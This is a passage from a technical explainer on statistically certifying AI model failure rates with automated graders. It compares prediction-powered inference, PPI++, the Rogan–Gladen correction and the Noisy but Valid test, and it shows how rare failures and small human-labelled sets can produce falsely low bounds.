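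The difference h − g is zero whenever the human and the grader agree. Its variance is the share of outputs on which they disagree, minus the square of the average difference. Here that is 0.12 − 0.04² = 0.118, compared with 0.16 for the human labels themselves. The standard error is 1.6 percentage points, a modest improvement on the 1.8 from human labels alone.

PPI can also make things worse. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, show that when people label only a small share of the outputs, PPI beats human labels alone only if

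Var(g) < 2 Cov(h, g).

The covariance, Cov(h, g), measures how strongly the grader's verdicts vary with the human labels. The example narrowly meets the condition, with 0.18 against 0.22. The grader from the start of this section falls far short of it when the model fails 0.1% of the time. The grader disagrees with the human labels on about 1% of outputs, nearly always by raising a false alarm, so h − g has ten times the variance of h. A tester using PPI would therefore need ten times as many human labels as one who didn't use the grader.

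### Choosing how much weight the grader gets

*PPI++* fixes this problem with an adjustable weight. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) write the estimate as

(average of h) + λ × (average of g over the N outputs − average of g over the n outputs).

If λ is 0, the grader has no influence. If λ is 1, the formula is ordinary PPI. The term in brackets is zero on average, so any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. The variance is

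Var(h)/n + λ² Var(g) (1/n + 1/N) − 2λ Cov(h, g)/n,

and it is smallest at

λ = Cov(h, g) / [(1 + n/N) Var(g)].

In the example, the covariance is 80/500 − 0.20 × 0.24 = 0.112, and the variance of the grader's verdicts over all 10,500 outputs is 0.179. This gives λ = 0.60, and the estimate is

20% + 0.60 × (23.3% − 24.0%) = 19.6%.

The grader flagged slightly fewer outputs in the large set than in the small one, which suggests that the 500 outputs contained slightly more failures than usual. PPI++ therefore slightly lowers the estimate from the human labels. The standard error is 1.4 percentage points.

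There is a simpler way to get the same answer. People found that 80 of the 120 flagged outputs were failures (66.7%), as were 20 of the 380 that the grader passed (5.3%). The grader flagged 23.3% of all 10,500 outputs, so the overall failure rate should be about

23.3% × 66.7% + 76.7% × 5.3% = 19.6%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for pass/fail labels, this method and PPI++ with the best weight are equivalent in large samples. It also proves that no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance in large samples without further assumptions or data.

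The five results for the example are below. The bounds are one-sided and use the normal approximation, which is reasonable with 100 human-labelled failures but inaccurate when there are few.

| Method | Estimated failure rate | Standard error (points) | 95% upper bound | Effective sample size |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Raw grader count | 23.3% | 0.4 | 24.0% | n/a |
| Human labels alone | 20.0% | 1.8 | 22.9% | 500 |
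| Rogan–Gladen | 19.0% | 2.1 | 22.5% | about 350 |
| PPI | 19.3% | 1.6 | 21.9% | about 630 |
| PPI++ | 19.6% | 1.4 | 21.8% | about 850 |

The raw count has the smallest standard error, but it estimates how often the grader flags outputs rather than how often the model fails. The Rogan–Gladen bound is lower than the bound from human labels alone only because its estimate happened to be lower in this sample.

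In practice the tester has to estimate λ from the same human labels, so PPI++ is no longer exactly unbiased. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that its intervals reach the promised confidence level as the number of labels grows, but they don't guarantee that level for any particular number of labels. With few labels, a badly estimated λ can also make the result less precise than using the human labels alone. Song and colleagues cite a result by Mani and colleagues (2025) for normally distributed data, in which PPI++ beats human labels alone only if the correlation between h and g is above 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is about 0.04 with 500 labels and 0.24 with 20.

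For the model that fails 0.1% of the time, the best weight is about 0.08. With that weight, PPI++ avoids the tenfold loss of ordinary PPI, but only by relying almost entirely on the human labels.

The idea is much older than language models. Song and colleagues point out that ordinary PPI matches the difference estimator from survey statistics, and that PPI++ corresponds to the generalised regression estimator from the same field.

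### The Noisy but Valid test

A certificate requires a yes-or-no decision, and Feng and colleagues designed their test for that purpose. It uses the same relation as the Rogan–Gladen correction, but instead of converting the flagged share into a failure rate, it converts the limit into a flagged share:

ε′ = f + (s − f) ε.

With a limit of 22%, ε′ is 10% + 70% × 22% = 25.4%. This is how often the grader would flag the outputs of a model exactly at the limit. The tester then subtracts a safety margin,

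1.645 × √[ε′(1 − ε′)/N + ε² s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − ε)² f(1 − f)/n₀],

and certifies the model if the grader flags less than the remainder. The first term under the root covers chance variation in the grader-only outputs, and the other two cover the uncertainty about the grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate.

In the example, the margin is 2.5 points, so the threshold is 22.9%. The grader flagged 23.3%, which is above the threshold, so the model is not certified. If the tester had treated the measured error rates as exact, the margin would have been only 0.7 points and the model would have passed. The model would also not be certified using the human labels alone, but it would be using PPI or PPI++, whose bounds are just below 22%.

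Feng and colleagues derive a condition under which their test refuses fewer safe models than a test on the human labels alone. In large samples, it does so if and only if

(s − f)² > [ε² s(1 − s)/r + (1 − ε)² f(1 − f)/(1 − r)] / [r(1 − r)].

At a true failure rate of 20%, the grader in the example does not meet the condition, since the left side is 0.49 and the right side is 0.67. A grader with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate meets it easily (0.72 against 0.36). But if the model improves and fails only 10% of the time, the right side rises to 0.84 and this second grader no longer meets the condition. The condition is much stricter when failures are rare. With a limit of 0.1%, a true rate of 0.05% and 90% sensitivity, the grader can flag at most about one in 4,400 acceptable outputs.

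Feng and colleagues tried the test on three public datasets with human labels. For Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, and Hate Speech Offensive, a collection of tweets, they tested small language models that classified each text, and a failure was a wrong classification. For SafeRLHF, they tested answers from Alpaca-7B, and a failure was an unsafe answer. Larger models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families served as graders. Because the data fixed the failure rates, the team varied the limit from 1% to 99% and repeated each test on 1,000 random samples.

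All the methods kept wrongful certificates at about 5%. With a good grader, the Noisy but Valid test rejected far fewer safe models than a test using human labels alone, but it lost this advantage when the grader was poor. PPI and its variants usually rejected even fewer safe models, especially with poor graders, although some did worse than the Noisy but Valid test in simulations with a very accurate grader. These results are for common failures. In one of the Hate Speech Offensive examples, the classifier was wrong 41% of the time.

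No method performed nearly as well as a version of the test that was given the grader's exact error rates. A tester can close part of this gap by assuming limits on those rates, for example that the sensitivity is at least 80%. But if the assumption is wrong, the test may certify unsafe models too often.

The team accepts lower statistical power than PPI because its own test shows what is wrong with a grader. A tester who learns that the false-positive rate is too high can rewrite the grader's instructions, whereas PPI reports only an average error.

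### A guarantee that holds only in large samples

The abstract of *Noisy but Valid* promises control of wrongful certificates in finite samples, but the theorem in the paper is weaker. It limits their probability to 5% plus a remainder that shrinks in proportion to

1/√N + 1/√n₁ + 1/√n₀.

The theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies this sum. In the example the sum is 0.16, so if the constant were 1, the guarantee would be 21% instead of 5%. The simulations suggest the real figure is much closer to 5%, but they cover only the settings the team tried.

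An appendix to the paper shows how a small human-labelled set can mislead. In one run, the classifier was wrong 41% of the time, the limit was 30%, and the tester had 25 human labels. The grader flagged all 8 of the labelled failures and 9 of the 17 acceptable outputs, so its measured false-positive rate was 53%. This raised the threshold so much that the classifier passed, even though the grader had flagged 45% of its outputs in the larger set. The Rogan–Gladen estimate from these numbers is −17%, an impossible failure rate that should have alerted the tester that the measured error rates were wrong. In another run, the 25 labels happened to include only 3 failures. This time the test on human labels alone wrongly certified the classifier, and the Noisy but Valid test did not certify it.

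The first run also shows a flaw in the margin. When the grader catches every labelled failure, s(1 − s) is zero, so the margin includes no uncertainty about the sensitivity, even though it was estimated from only eight examples. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may be inaccurate for very small human-labelled sets and rare failures, and suggest using Clopper–Pearson bounds instead.

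### Which correction to use

If people can label a random sample of the new model's outputs, PPI++ is the best of these methods. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples PPI always has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the grader is perfect, and that PPI++ does at least as well as PPI. The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse because it uses human labels only to measure the grader's error rates. It doesn't use the direct evidence about the model that 100 of the 500 labelled outputs were failures.

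In simulations with 2,000 outputs, of which people labelled 1% to 10%, Chen and colleagues found that PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than ordinary PPI intervals. When the grader was right only 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

They also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals. Each estimate used 41 to 49 human votes and either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the grader. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 percentage points wide and contained the true rate about 90% of the time. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they ruled out little. Intervals from the raw grader count never contained the true rate in three of the six combinations of rival and grader.

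Lee and colleagues nonetheless recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction, because it can survive a change in the failure rate that biases PPI. Suppose the 500 human-labelled outputs came from an older model that failed 5% of the time, and the new model fails 20% of the time. The grader has 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate on both. It flags 13.5% of the old model's outputs and 24% of the new one's. On average, PPI will estimate the new model's failure rate as

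24% + (5% − 13.5%) = 15.5%.

PPI++ gives about 7%, because it relies more heavily on the old model's human labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives (24% − 10%)/70%, or exactly 20%. This correction requires only that the grader's two error rates stay the same, and these don't depend on how often the model fails.

A grader's error rates often depend on which model's outputs it is checking, so rates measured on one model may not hold for a new one. If the new model's failures are subtler and the grader catches only 50% of them, the grader will flag 18% of outputs, and the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old sensitivity will give an estimated failure rate of 11%. A more capable model could plausibly produce such failures, and the underestimate would make it look safer than it is.

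Fiedler found large differences of this kind on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, its Youden's index was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. In one biology comparison, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates ranked the less accurate model higher, with high confidence. In a simulation where the index was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the correction with shared error rates was further off than the raw grader counts.

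To check whether error rates carry over, the tester has to label outputs from each model, which takes much of the labour that reuse was supposed to save. If those labels are a random sample, the tester can use them in PPI++ instead.

### A random draw and a fixed grader

PPI and PPI++ require the human-labelled outputs to be a random sample from the same pool as the rest. Reviewers may break this condition without noticing, for example by skipping long conversations or starting with the outputs that users complained about. The worst case is a tester who sends people only the flagged outputs because those seem most worth checking. In the example, a third of the flagged outputs were acceptable, so PPI would subtract 33.3% from 23.3% and estimate a failure rate of −10%. The labels would also contain no information about failures that the grader missed. If the tester deliberately labels some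 kinds of output more often than others, the formulas need weights to correct for that.

A partial check is to compare how often the grader flags outputs in the two sets. In the example, it flags 24.0% and 23.3%, a smaller gap than the two points or so that chance alone would typically produce, so nothing looks wrong. A large gap would show that the draw wasn't random, but a small gap is inconclusive because reviewers might have skipped outputs for a reason unrelated to the grader's verdict. Song and colleagues regard the condition as largely untestable, so the best protection is to choose the outputs with a random number generator and label every one chosen.

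The tester must also choose the grader before using the human labels to correct it. Suppose the tester writes twenty versions of the grader's instructions and keeps the one that agrees best with the 500 labels. Some of that agreement is luck, so the grader will make more mistakes on the other 10,000 outputs than the labels suggest. Song and colleagues use the term double-dipping for choosing and correcting a grader with the same labels. In their test on house prices predicted from satellite images, double-dipping made the confidence intervals too narrow, so they missed the true value too often. Feng and colleagues require testers either to choose the grader on separate labels or to correct for the number of graders tried, for example with Bonferroni's method.

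The same rule covers any later change. If the company that hosts the grader updates it between the 500 outputs and the 10,000, the errors measured on the 500 are those of a different grader from the one that checks the 10,000.

Setting aside 100 labels for choosing the grader would leave 400 for the correction. If labels are too scarce for that and the tester wants to train a grader on them, the tester can use cross-fitting instead. The tester divides the labels into, say, five groups and trains five graders, each on four of the groups. The correction for each grader uses only the group left out of its training, so every label is used for both training and correction.

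## How many human labels a grader can save

In the example with 500 human labels, PPI++ was about as precise as 850 human labels alone would have been. Even unlimited grader labels would raise this effective sample size only to about 880.

With unlimited grader labels, we would know exactly how often the grader flags an output. But we could use only the 500 human labels to estimate what share of flagged outputs are failures and what share of passed outputs are.

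### The ceiling

Let ρ be the correlation between the human label h and the grader's verdict g, so that

ρ² = Cov(h, g)² / [Var(h) Var(g)].

This is the share of the variation in the human labels that the grader's verdicts account for. Putting the best weight λ into the variance formula for PPI++ gives

[Var(h)/n] × [1 − ρ² × N/(n + N)].

As the number of grader-only outputs N grows, the fraction N/(n + N) approaches 1. The variance from human labels alone is Var(h)/n, so the grader multiplies the effective sample size by at most

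1/(1 − ρ²).

In the example, ρ² is 0.43 and the factor is 1.75. The factor is 2 when ρ² is 0.5 and 10 when ρ² is 0.9.

A moderate number of grader labels usually gets close to the ceiling. In simulations with 50 human labels, *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) found that the gains level off at around 10 to 20 grader labels per human label. A very accurate grader needs more labels to get close to its ceiling. If ρ² is 0.81, the ceiling is a factor of 5.3, but ten grader labels per human label give a factor of only 3.8.

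No unbiased estimator can beat this ceiling. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved this for samples of any size, not just the large samples covered by the later proof from Chen and colleagues. Their theorem applies to every unbiased estimator that uses n outputs labeled by both humans and the grader and N outputs labeled only by the grader, provided that the labels are pass/fail and all the outputs are random draws. The proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator. With three unknowns (the failure rate and the grader's two error rates), this bound equals the variance of PPI++ with the best weight.

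### When the saving cannot exceed a factor of two

Dorner and colleagues focused on new models that are better than any model available to judge them. Suppose a model answers exam questions and a grader marks the answers. By their main theorem, if the grader's marks are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the grader can at most double the effective sample size.

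In safety testing, the model's score is its share of acceptable outputs, or one minus its failure rate, so the condition holds when the grader disagrees with people at least as often as the model fails. If a model fails 0.1% of the time, the cap applies to every grader that agrees with people on at most 99.9% of outputs.

The grader's disagreements with people are its misses plus its false alarms. The model's failures are the grader's misses plus the failures it catches. So there are at least as many disagreements as failures exactly when there are at least as many false alarms as caught failures, which means that the grader's precision is 50% or less. Write v for precision and, as before, r for the failure rate, s for sensitivity and G for the share of outputs flagged. Then

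ρ² = s × v × (1 − G/s)² / [(1 − r)(1 − G)].

If a grader flags a larger share of failures than of acceptable outputs, the last part of this formula is at most 1, because G/s equals r/v and so is at least as large as both G and r. ρ² is then at most sensitivity times precision, so if the grader's precision is 50% or less, ρ² is at most 0.5.

The cap doesn't apply to the grader in the running example, because the grader disagrees with people on 12% of outputs and the model fails on 20%. Even so, the grader less than doubles the effective sample size.

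The limit is higher for a more accurate grader. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the grader disagrees with people k times as often as the model fails, with k below 1, the factor is at most 2/k, or 20 for k = 0.1. When failures are rare, the formula above gives a tighter limit of 1 + 1/k, or 11 for the same k, which the grader reaches only if it catches every failure.

The cap can also be much lower than a factor of two. If the questions are yes/no and the model gets right every question that the judge would get right, the judge can increase the effective sample size by at most 12.5%. A better model then also gets a lower raw score, because the judge marks each additional correct answer as wrong.

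### Experiments and ways round the cap

Dorner and colleagues calculated the ceiling for leading models of 2024. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, they used one model's answers as the answer key for another. The factor stayed below two, often far below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot replies, the factor with GPT-4 as the judge came close to two for some of the six models but never reached it.

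They also tried replacing the judge's verdict with a probability, which keeps information about how sure the judge is. Using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B always raised the factor on MMLU. But the factor stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5 and for slightly weaker models such as GPT-4, and rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B.

The cap doesn't apply if judging an output is much easier than producing a good one. For example, a program that reads a bank's records can detect almost perfectly whether an AI assistant made a payment it shouldn't have. A developer with plenty of training data may also be able to build a specialised grader that is accurate enough. But the grader has to be more accurate as the model improves. One that agrees with people 99% of the time could more than double the effective sample size for a model that fails 5% of the time, but not for one that fails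 0.5% of the time.

Sampling some kinds of output more heavily than others can also push savings past the cap, though the 1/(1 − ρ²) ceiling still holds within each kind. Dorner and colleagues checked by what factor a judge could reduce the number of labels needed within each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The factor stayed below two in every subject when GPT-4 judged two stronger models, Claude and Llama 3.1 405B. When those models judged GPT-4 instead, it exceeded two in 6 subjects with Claude as the judge and in 1 with Llama.

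A tester can also accept some bias, since the ceiling applies only to unbiased estimators. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the grader's two error rates together, choosing the values that make the observed labels most likely. It restricts each error rate to a range that, based on the human-labelled outputs, has a 75% probability of containing it. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike. Applying the method separately to groups of outputs, sorted by the grader's confidence, reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. Those reductions are equivalent to having roughly 10% and 43% more human labels.

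The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. But a method with a small average error can still be unsuitable for certificates, because any bias that lowers the estimated failure rate makes wrongful certificates more likely. The ranges that Shen and colleagues use also exclude the true error rate about a quarter of the time.

### What happens when failures are rare

When the model rarely fails and the grader flags few outputs, the last part of the formula for ρ² is close to 1, so

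ρ² ≈ sensitivity × precision.

Precision is the difficulty, because false alarms so easily outnumber caught failures. The table shows what a grader with 90% sensitivity can save when the model fails 0.1% of the time:

| False-positive rate | Precision | ρ² | Largest possible factor | Agreement with people |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 8% | 0.07 | 1.08 | 98.99% |
| 0.1% | 47% | 0.43 | 1.7 | 99.89% |
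| 0.01% | 90% | 0.81 | 5.3 | 99.98% |
| 0% | 100% | 0.90 | 10 | 99.99% |

If the grader has a 1% false-positive rate, unlimited automated grading increases the effective sample size by about 8%. The tester would still need about 9,300 human labels to match the precision of 10,000. With a 0.01% false-positive rate, about 1,900 would be enough.

The first grader in the table is a decent one. The same grader could increase the effective sample size about fivefold if the model failed 10% of the time, but only by a factor of 1.7 at a failure rate of 1%. A grader therefore saves fewer labels when the model it checks fails less often.

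Catching more failures saves few additional labels when most flags are false alarms. Raising the first grader's sensitivity from 90% to 100% would increase the saving only from 8% to 10%. But a grader that catches just half of the failures and has a false-positive rate of 0.01% could increase the effective sample size by about 70%. A developer who only wanted to save labels would therefore make the grader flag fewer outputs, even if it missed more failures.

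### Why high agreement says little

When failures are rare, how often a grader agrees with people is almost no guide to how many labels it can save, though researchers often report agreement to justify using a grader. If a model fails 0.1% of the time, a grader that never flags anything saves no labels, but it agrees with people on 99.9% of outputs, which is more than the graders in the first two rows of the table.

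Dorner and colleagues prove that a grader can agree with people at any rate from 50% to just under 100% and still save no human labels, even if its average error is zero. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time and a grader flags 1% of outputs at random. The grader agrees with people on 98% of outputs and flags the right share. But the tester doesn't know that the share is right, and checking it takes as many human labels as measuring the failure rate directly.

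Many papers report Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. κ depends heavily on how common failures are in the sample. A grader with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate has a κ of 0.89 if half the outputs are failures, but only 0.15 if 0.1% are.

Safety researchers often measure agreement between automated graders and humans on samples selected to cover many kinds of harm. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, reports an average κ of 0.64 between GPT-4o and human annotators on 3,000 outputs balanced across harm categories, languages and models. *Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of reasoning models, used a balanced sample of 80 examples and found a κ of 0.71 for the models' reasoning and 0.74 for their final answers. It concludes that its automated judges are a reliable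 proxy for human safety judgments.

These figures can't show how much either grader would save on a model that rarely fails. If half the outputs in a sample are failures, κ equals sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. A κ of 0.74 could come from a grader with 87% sensitivity and a 13% false-positive rate, or from one with 74% sensitivity and no false positives. For a model that fails 0.1% of the time, the first would save about 0.5% of the human labels and the second about 74%. A sample of 80 outputs is too small to distinguish these two cases. Even if the grader produced no false positives on the 40 acceptable outputs, the 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate would be 7.2%.

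Agreement can also vary with what the grader is judging. Kim's *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) cites a study of empathic communication in which κ between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 criteria.

Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a grader is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2. By this rule, the grader in the first row of the table is too poor to use, although it agrees with people 99% of the time. Arawjo also simulated researchers who run statistical tests on uncorrected grader scores. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

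### Savings that researchers have measured

Most measured savings are modest, and nearly all are for common outcomes. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval Done Right*, tested PPI++ with machine-made labels on real data. The effective sample size rose by about 50% when they estimated the accuracy of image classifiers, using each classifier's own confidence as the machine-made label, and by a similar amount when they evaluated models that predict how mutations affect a protein.

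Boyeau and colleagues also ranked 20 language models using 16,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the effective sample size rose by 20% to 25%. Across all the graders they tried, it rose by 20% to 35%. None of these experiments involved rare failures, and they warn that machine-made labels may not be trustworthy enough to certify a model's worst-case safety.

Dorner and colleagues looked at earlier uses of PPI in model evaluation and found similar gains. The effective sample size rarely grew by more than 50% and never doubled.

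Chen, Guo and Li turn the ceiling into a rule for planning a study. With unlimited machine predictions, a study needs about 1 − ρ² times as many human labels as it would without them. They tried this on three medical datasets, each with three prediction models of different quality, and calculated how many labels would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a chosen size.

| What the study estimates | ρ² | Labels needed without predictions | Labels needed with predictions |
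|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Difference in the shares of two types of pancreas cell | 0.14 to 0.98 | 785 | 306 to 740 |
| Average blood pressure | 0.22 to 0.26 | 187 | 142 to 149 |
| Share of skin images that show melanoma (1.8%) | below 0.05 | 1,334 | 1,296 to 1,310 |

The two types of pancreas cell were about equally common, and the best prediction model identified them almost perfectly. The study would have needed only about 20 labels with unlimited predictions, but it needed 306 because the calculation assumed predictions for just 500 additional cells.

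Melanoma is the only rare outcome in any of these studies, and the predictions saved at most 38 of the 1,334 labels. Given one image with melanoma and one without, the best prediction model would score the melanoma image higher 83% of the time. But because so few images showed melanoma, most of those the model scored as suspicious were harmless. Melanoma was still far more common, at 1.8% of the images, than many of the failures that a safety certificate has to rule out.

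Kim derives a similar rule for expert reviews of AI outputs. A study that would need 200 human reviews could use 65 instead if it also had 2,000 language-model ratings and ρ² were 0.70. At that ρ², adding more ratings could not reduce the number below 60. Kim calculated these figures from a formula rather than measuring them in real reviews, and the calculations don't cover rare failures.

Kim warns that a pilot study may overestimate ρ², which would leave the main study with too few human reviews. A pilot of ordinary size can barely estimate ρ² when failures are rare. If a model fails 0.1% of the time, a random pilot of 1,000 outputs will contain one failure on average. To show with 95% confidence that the grader's false-positive rate is below 0.01%, people would have to label about 30,000 acceptable outputs, and the grader would have to pass all of them. Without that evidence, the tester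 can't know in advance whether the grader will save 8% of the labels or 80%.

### A small variance does not guarantee a valid bound

The ceiling applies to the variance of an estimate, but certification requires an upper bound on the failure rate that is rarely too low. When failures are rare, an estimate can have a small variance and still give a bound that is usually too low.

Suppose a model fails 0.1% of the time, and the grader misses half of the failures but raises no false alarms. Then ρ² is 0.5, so 1,000 human labels with unlimited automated grading give an estimate with the same variance as 2,000 human labels alone. However, only one output in 2,000 is a failure that the grader misses, so there is a 61% chance that the 1,000 human-labelled outputs include none of these.

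In that case, the grader's labels match all the human labels, so PPI makes no correction. Its estimate is the share of outputs that the grader flags, about 0.05%. With a million grader labels, the usual 95% upper bound is about 0.054%, little more than half the true failure rate. The bound is therefore too low at least 61% of the time, when it should be too low at most 5%.

If the grader might miss every failure, running it on more outputs doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed, because its verdicts could be the same for an unsafe model as for a perfect one. To rule out that 0.1% of outputs are failures the grader missed, people would have to label 2,995 random outputs without finding one, as many as in a test with no grader. To certify the model with fewer human labels, the tester needs evidence that the grader catches most failures.

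## Keeping the guarantee when labels or failures are few

PPI++ estimates the grader's weight λ from the same human labels as the failure rate. This does almost no harm when there are plenty of labelled failures. With only a few dozen labels, or with thousands that contain hardly any failures, the estimated weight can be badly wrong, and the usual interval does not account for that error.

### The cost of estimating the weight

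Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, calculate this cost when grader labels are unlimited. For normally distributed data, PPI++ multiplies the variance from human labels alone by

[n − (n − 2)ρ²] / (n − 1),

where ρ is the correlation between the human labels and the grader's verdicts. With 20 labels and a useless grader (ρ = 0), the variance rises by 5%. PPI++ helps only if this factor is below 1, which gives the threshold of 1/√(n − 2) mentioned earlier.

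Cross-fitting, described earlier for training graders, can also stop a label from influencing the weight applied to it. The tester estimates the weight from one half of the labels and the failure rate from the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two failure rate estimates. Each weight comes from half as many labels, so the threshold rises to 1/√(n/2 − 2). For 20 labels, that is 0.35 instead of 0.24.

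These thresholds can be too optimistic for other kinds of data. Mani and colleagues tested PPI++ on predictions from AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. The predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. The formulas imply that they should help with at least 4 labels, or 8 with cross-fitting, but in the experiments it took 10 labels, or 20 with cross-fitting, before they helped.

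Their main theorem covers any distribution with finite fourth moments. It gives the variance of the cross-fitted estimate as

Var(h)/n − Cov(h, g)²/[n Var(g)] + E[(error in the estimated covariance)²]/[n Var(g)] + a term for the dependence between the halves.

The subtracted term is the gain from using the grader, and the last two terms are the loss from having to estimate its weight. If the typical error in the estimated covariance is larger than the covariance itself, using the grader makes the estimate worse.

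### An interval that can only get narrower

Without cross-fitting, software usually estimates the variance of PPI++ as

[estimated Var(h) − (estimated Cov(h, g))² / Var(g)] / n.

The subtracted term is a square divided by a variance, so it can't be negative, and the interval is never wider than the usual one from human labels alone, however bad the grader is. In a sample of 20, even a grader that tosses a coin will agree with people slightly more or less often than expected. On average, this chance difference lowers the reported variance by about 5% and raises the true variance by about the same amount.

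On the AlphaFold data with 20 labels, these intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than cross-fitted intervals or those from human labels alone. The estimates were good and tended to have smaller errors than the cross-fitted ones, so the problem was in the reported uncertainty.

Arawjo's evalstats package keeps the labels together but corrects for uncertainty in the weight. It resamples the labelled outputs 800 times and finds the share of resamples in which the estimated weight is at least one half. The final weight is n/(n + 20) times the original estimate plus 20/(n + 20) times this share. The package also widens the interval to allow for error in the weight. In Arawjo's tests, cross-fitting kept the rate of false findings slightly closer to 5%, but its intervals were wider. Cross-fitting also did much worse when the labelled outputs were not a random sample.

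### Few failures are a separate problem

With 1,000 labels, the formula for normal data suggests that any grader with a correlation above 0.03 will help. But if a model fails 0.1% of the time, 1,000 labels contain only one failure on average, and the estimated weight depends almost entirely on how many failures the sample happens to contain.

Suppose the grader is perfect, so the best weight is 1. The tester knows Var(g) accurately from the large set of grader labels, but has to estimate the covariance from the 1,000 human labels. The estimated weight then roughly equals the number of labelled failures:

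| Failures among 1,000 labels | Probability | Estimated weight | Estimated failure rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 37% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 18% | 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 6% | 3 | −0.3% |

Over all possible samples, the average estimate is about zero. This agrees with the formula Mani and colleagues derive for the bias of PPI++, which is about −λ/n when failures are rare. Capping the weight at 1, as evalstats does, raises the average estimate to only 0.063%, which is still more than a third too low.

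Cross-fitting removes the bias but makes the estimate very noisy. For a perfect grader and rare failures, the theorem implies that cross-fitting multiplies the variance from human labels alone by about

4 / (expected number of labelled failures).

When the labelled set is expected to contain one failure, using the grader quadruples the variance. Even a perfect grader helps only if the labelled set contains more than four failures on average, which requires over 4,000 labels at a failure rate of 0.1%.

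### A certificate from 100 clean labels

With 100 labels and a failure rate of 0.1%, the labelled sample contains no failures about nine times out of ten. The tester then can't estimate the grader's sensitivity, because there are no labelled failures for it to catch or miss. This rules out the Rogan–Gladen correction and the Noisy but Valid test. PPI and PPI++ still produce a bound, but it can be even further off than in the earlier example with 1,000 labels.

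Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the model fails 0.2% of the time. The grader catches 40% of failures and raises no false alarms, so it flags about 800 of a million outputs. There is an 82% chance that the 100 human-labelled outputs contain no failures. In that case the grader flags none of them and agrees with the human on every one, so the estimated variance of the correction is zero.

| Method | Estimated failure rate | 95% upper bound |
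|---|---:|---:|
| PPI | 0.080% | 0.085% |
| PPI++ | 0% | 0% |
| Human labels alone, normal approximation | 0% | 0% |
| Human labels alone, exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0% | 2.95% |

PPI and PPI++ would therefore certify this model at least 82% of the time, although it fails twice as often as the limit allows. With PPI++, the 800 flags don't affect the result, because the estimated covariance is zero, which makes their weight zero. The bound of 0% would satisfy any limit. A model that fails 1% of the time would get the same certificate in 37% of tests.

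The resampling in evalstats doesn't help here, because it has the same flaw as the bootstrap. Arawjo acknowledges that the package treats 100% agreement as proof of a perfect grader. As a stopgap, he suggests adding two invented outputs to the labelled set, one false alarm and one missed failure. In this example, that raises the PPI bound from 0.085% to about 2.4%. The new bound is much better, but a model that fails 2.4% of the time would still produce 100 clean labels in about 9% of tests.

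### How often intervals contain the true rate

In September 2026, Arawjo published simulations of many kinds of interval on small test sets. For pass/fail data, the simulations covered twelve success rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 repetitions for each combination of rate and sample size. The table shows how often 95% intervals from directly labelled outputs contained the true rate.

| Interval | With 15 outputs | Average over all sizes | Worst setting |
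|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal approximation | 69.1% | 82.6% | 16.6% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 82.5% | 16.6% |
| Jeffreys | 96.3% | 95.6% | 89.0% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 98.6% | 97.6% | 95.0% |

The normal approximation's coverage improved to 80% with 30 outputs and 91% with 100. Coverage is worst when the true rate is near 0% or 100%. If a model fails 2% of the time, 74% of samples of 15 outputs contain no failures, and the intervals computed from those samples exclude the true rate.

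Arawjo, like Bowyer and colleagues, recommends the Wilson interval, but of these five intervals only Clopper–Pearson kept 95% coverage in every setting. Its intervals were about 10% wider than Wilson's.

He also tested nine grader-corrected significance tests, which compare average scores between models or groups. With 15 to 80 human labels, these tests falsely reported a difference in 4.4% to 5.3% of simulations on average, while tests on uncorrected grader scores did so in 15% to 17%. In the worst of 2,046 settings, the corrected tests were wrong 10% to 12.5% of the time. But each setting had only 200 runs, so chance alone would produce a worst case of about 11%.

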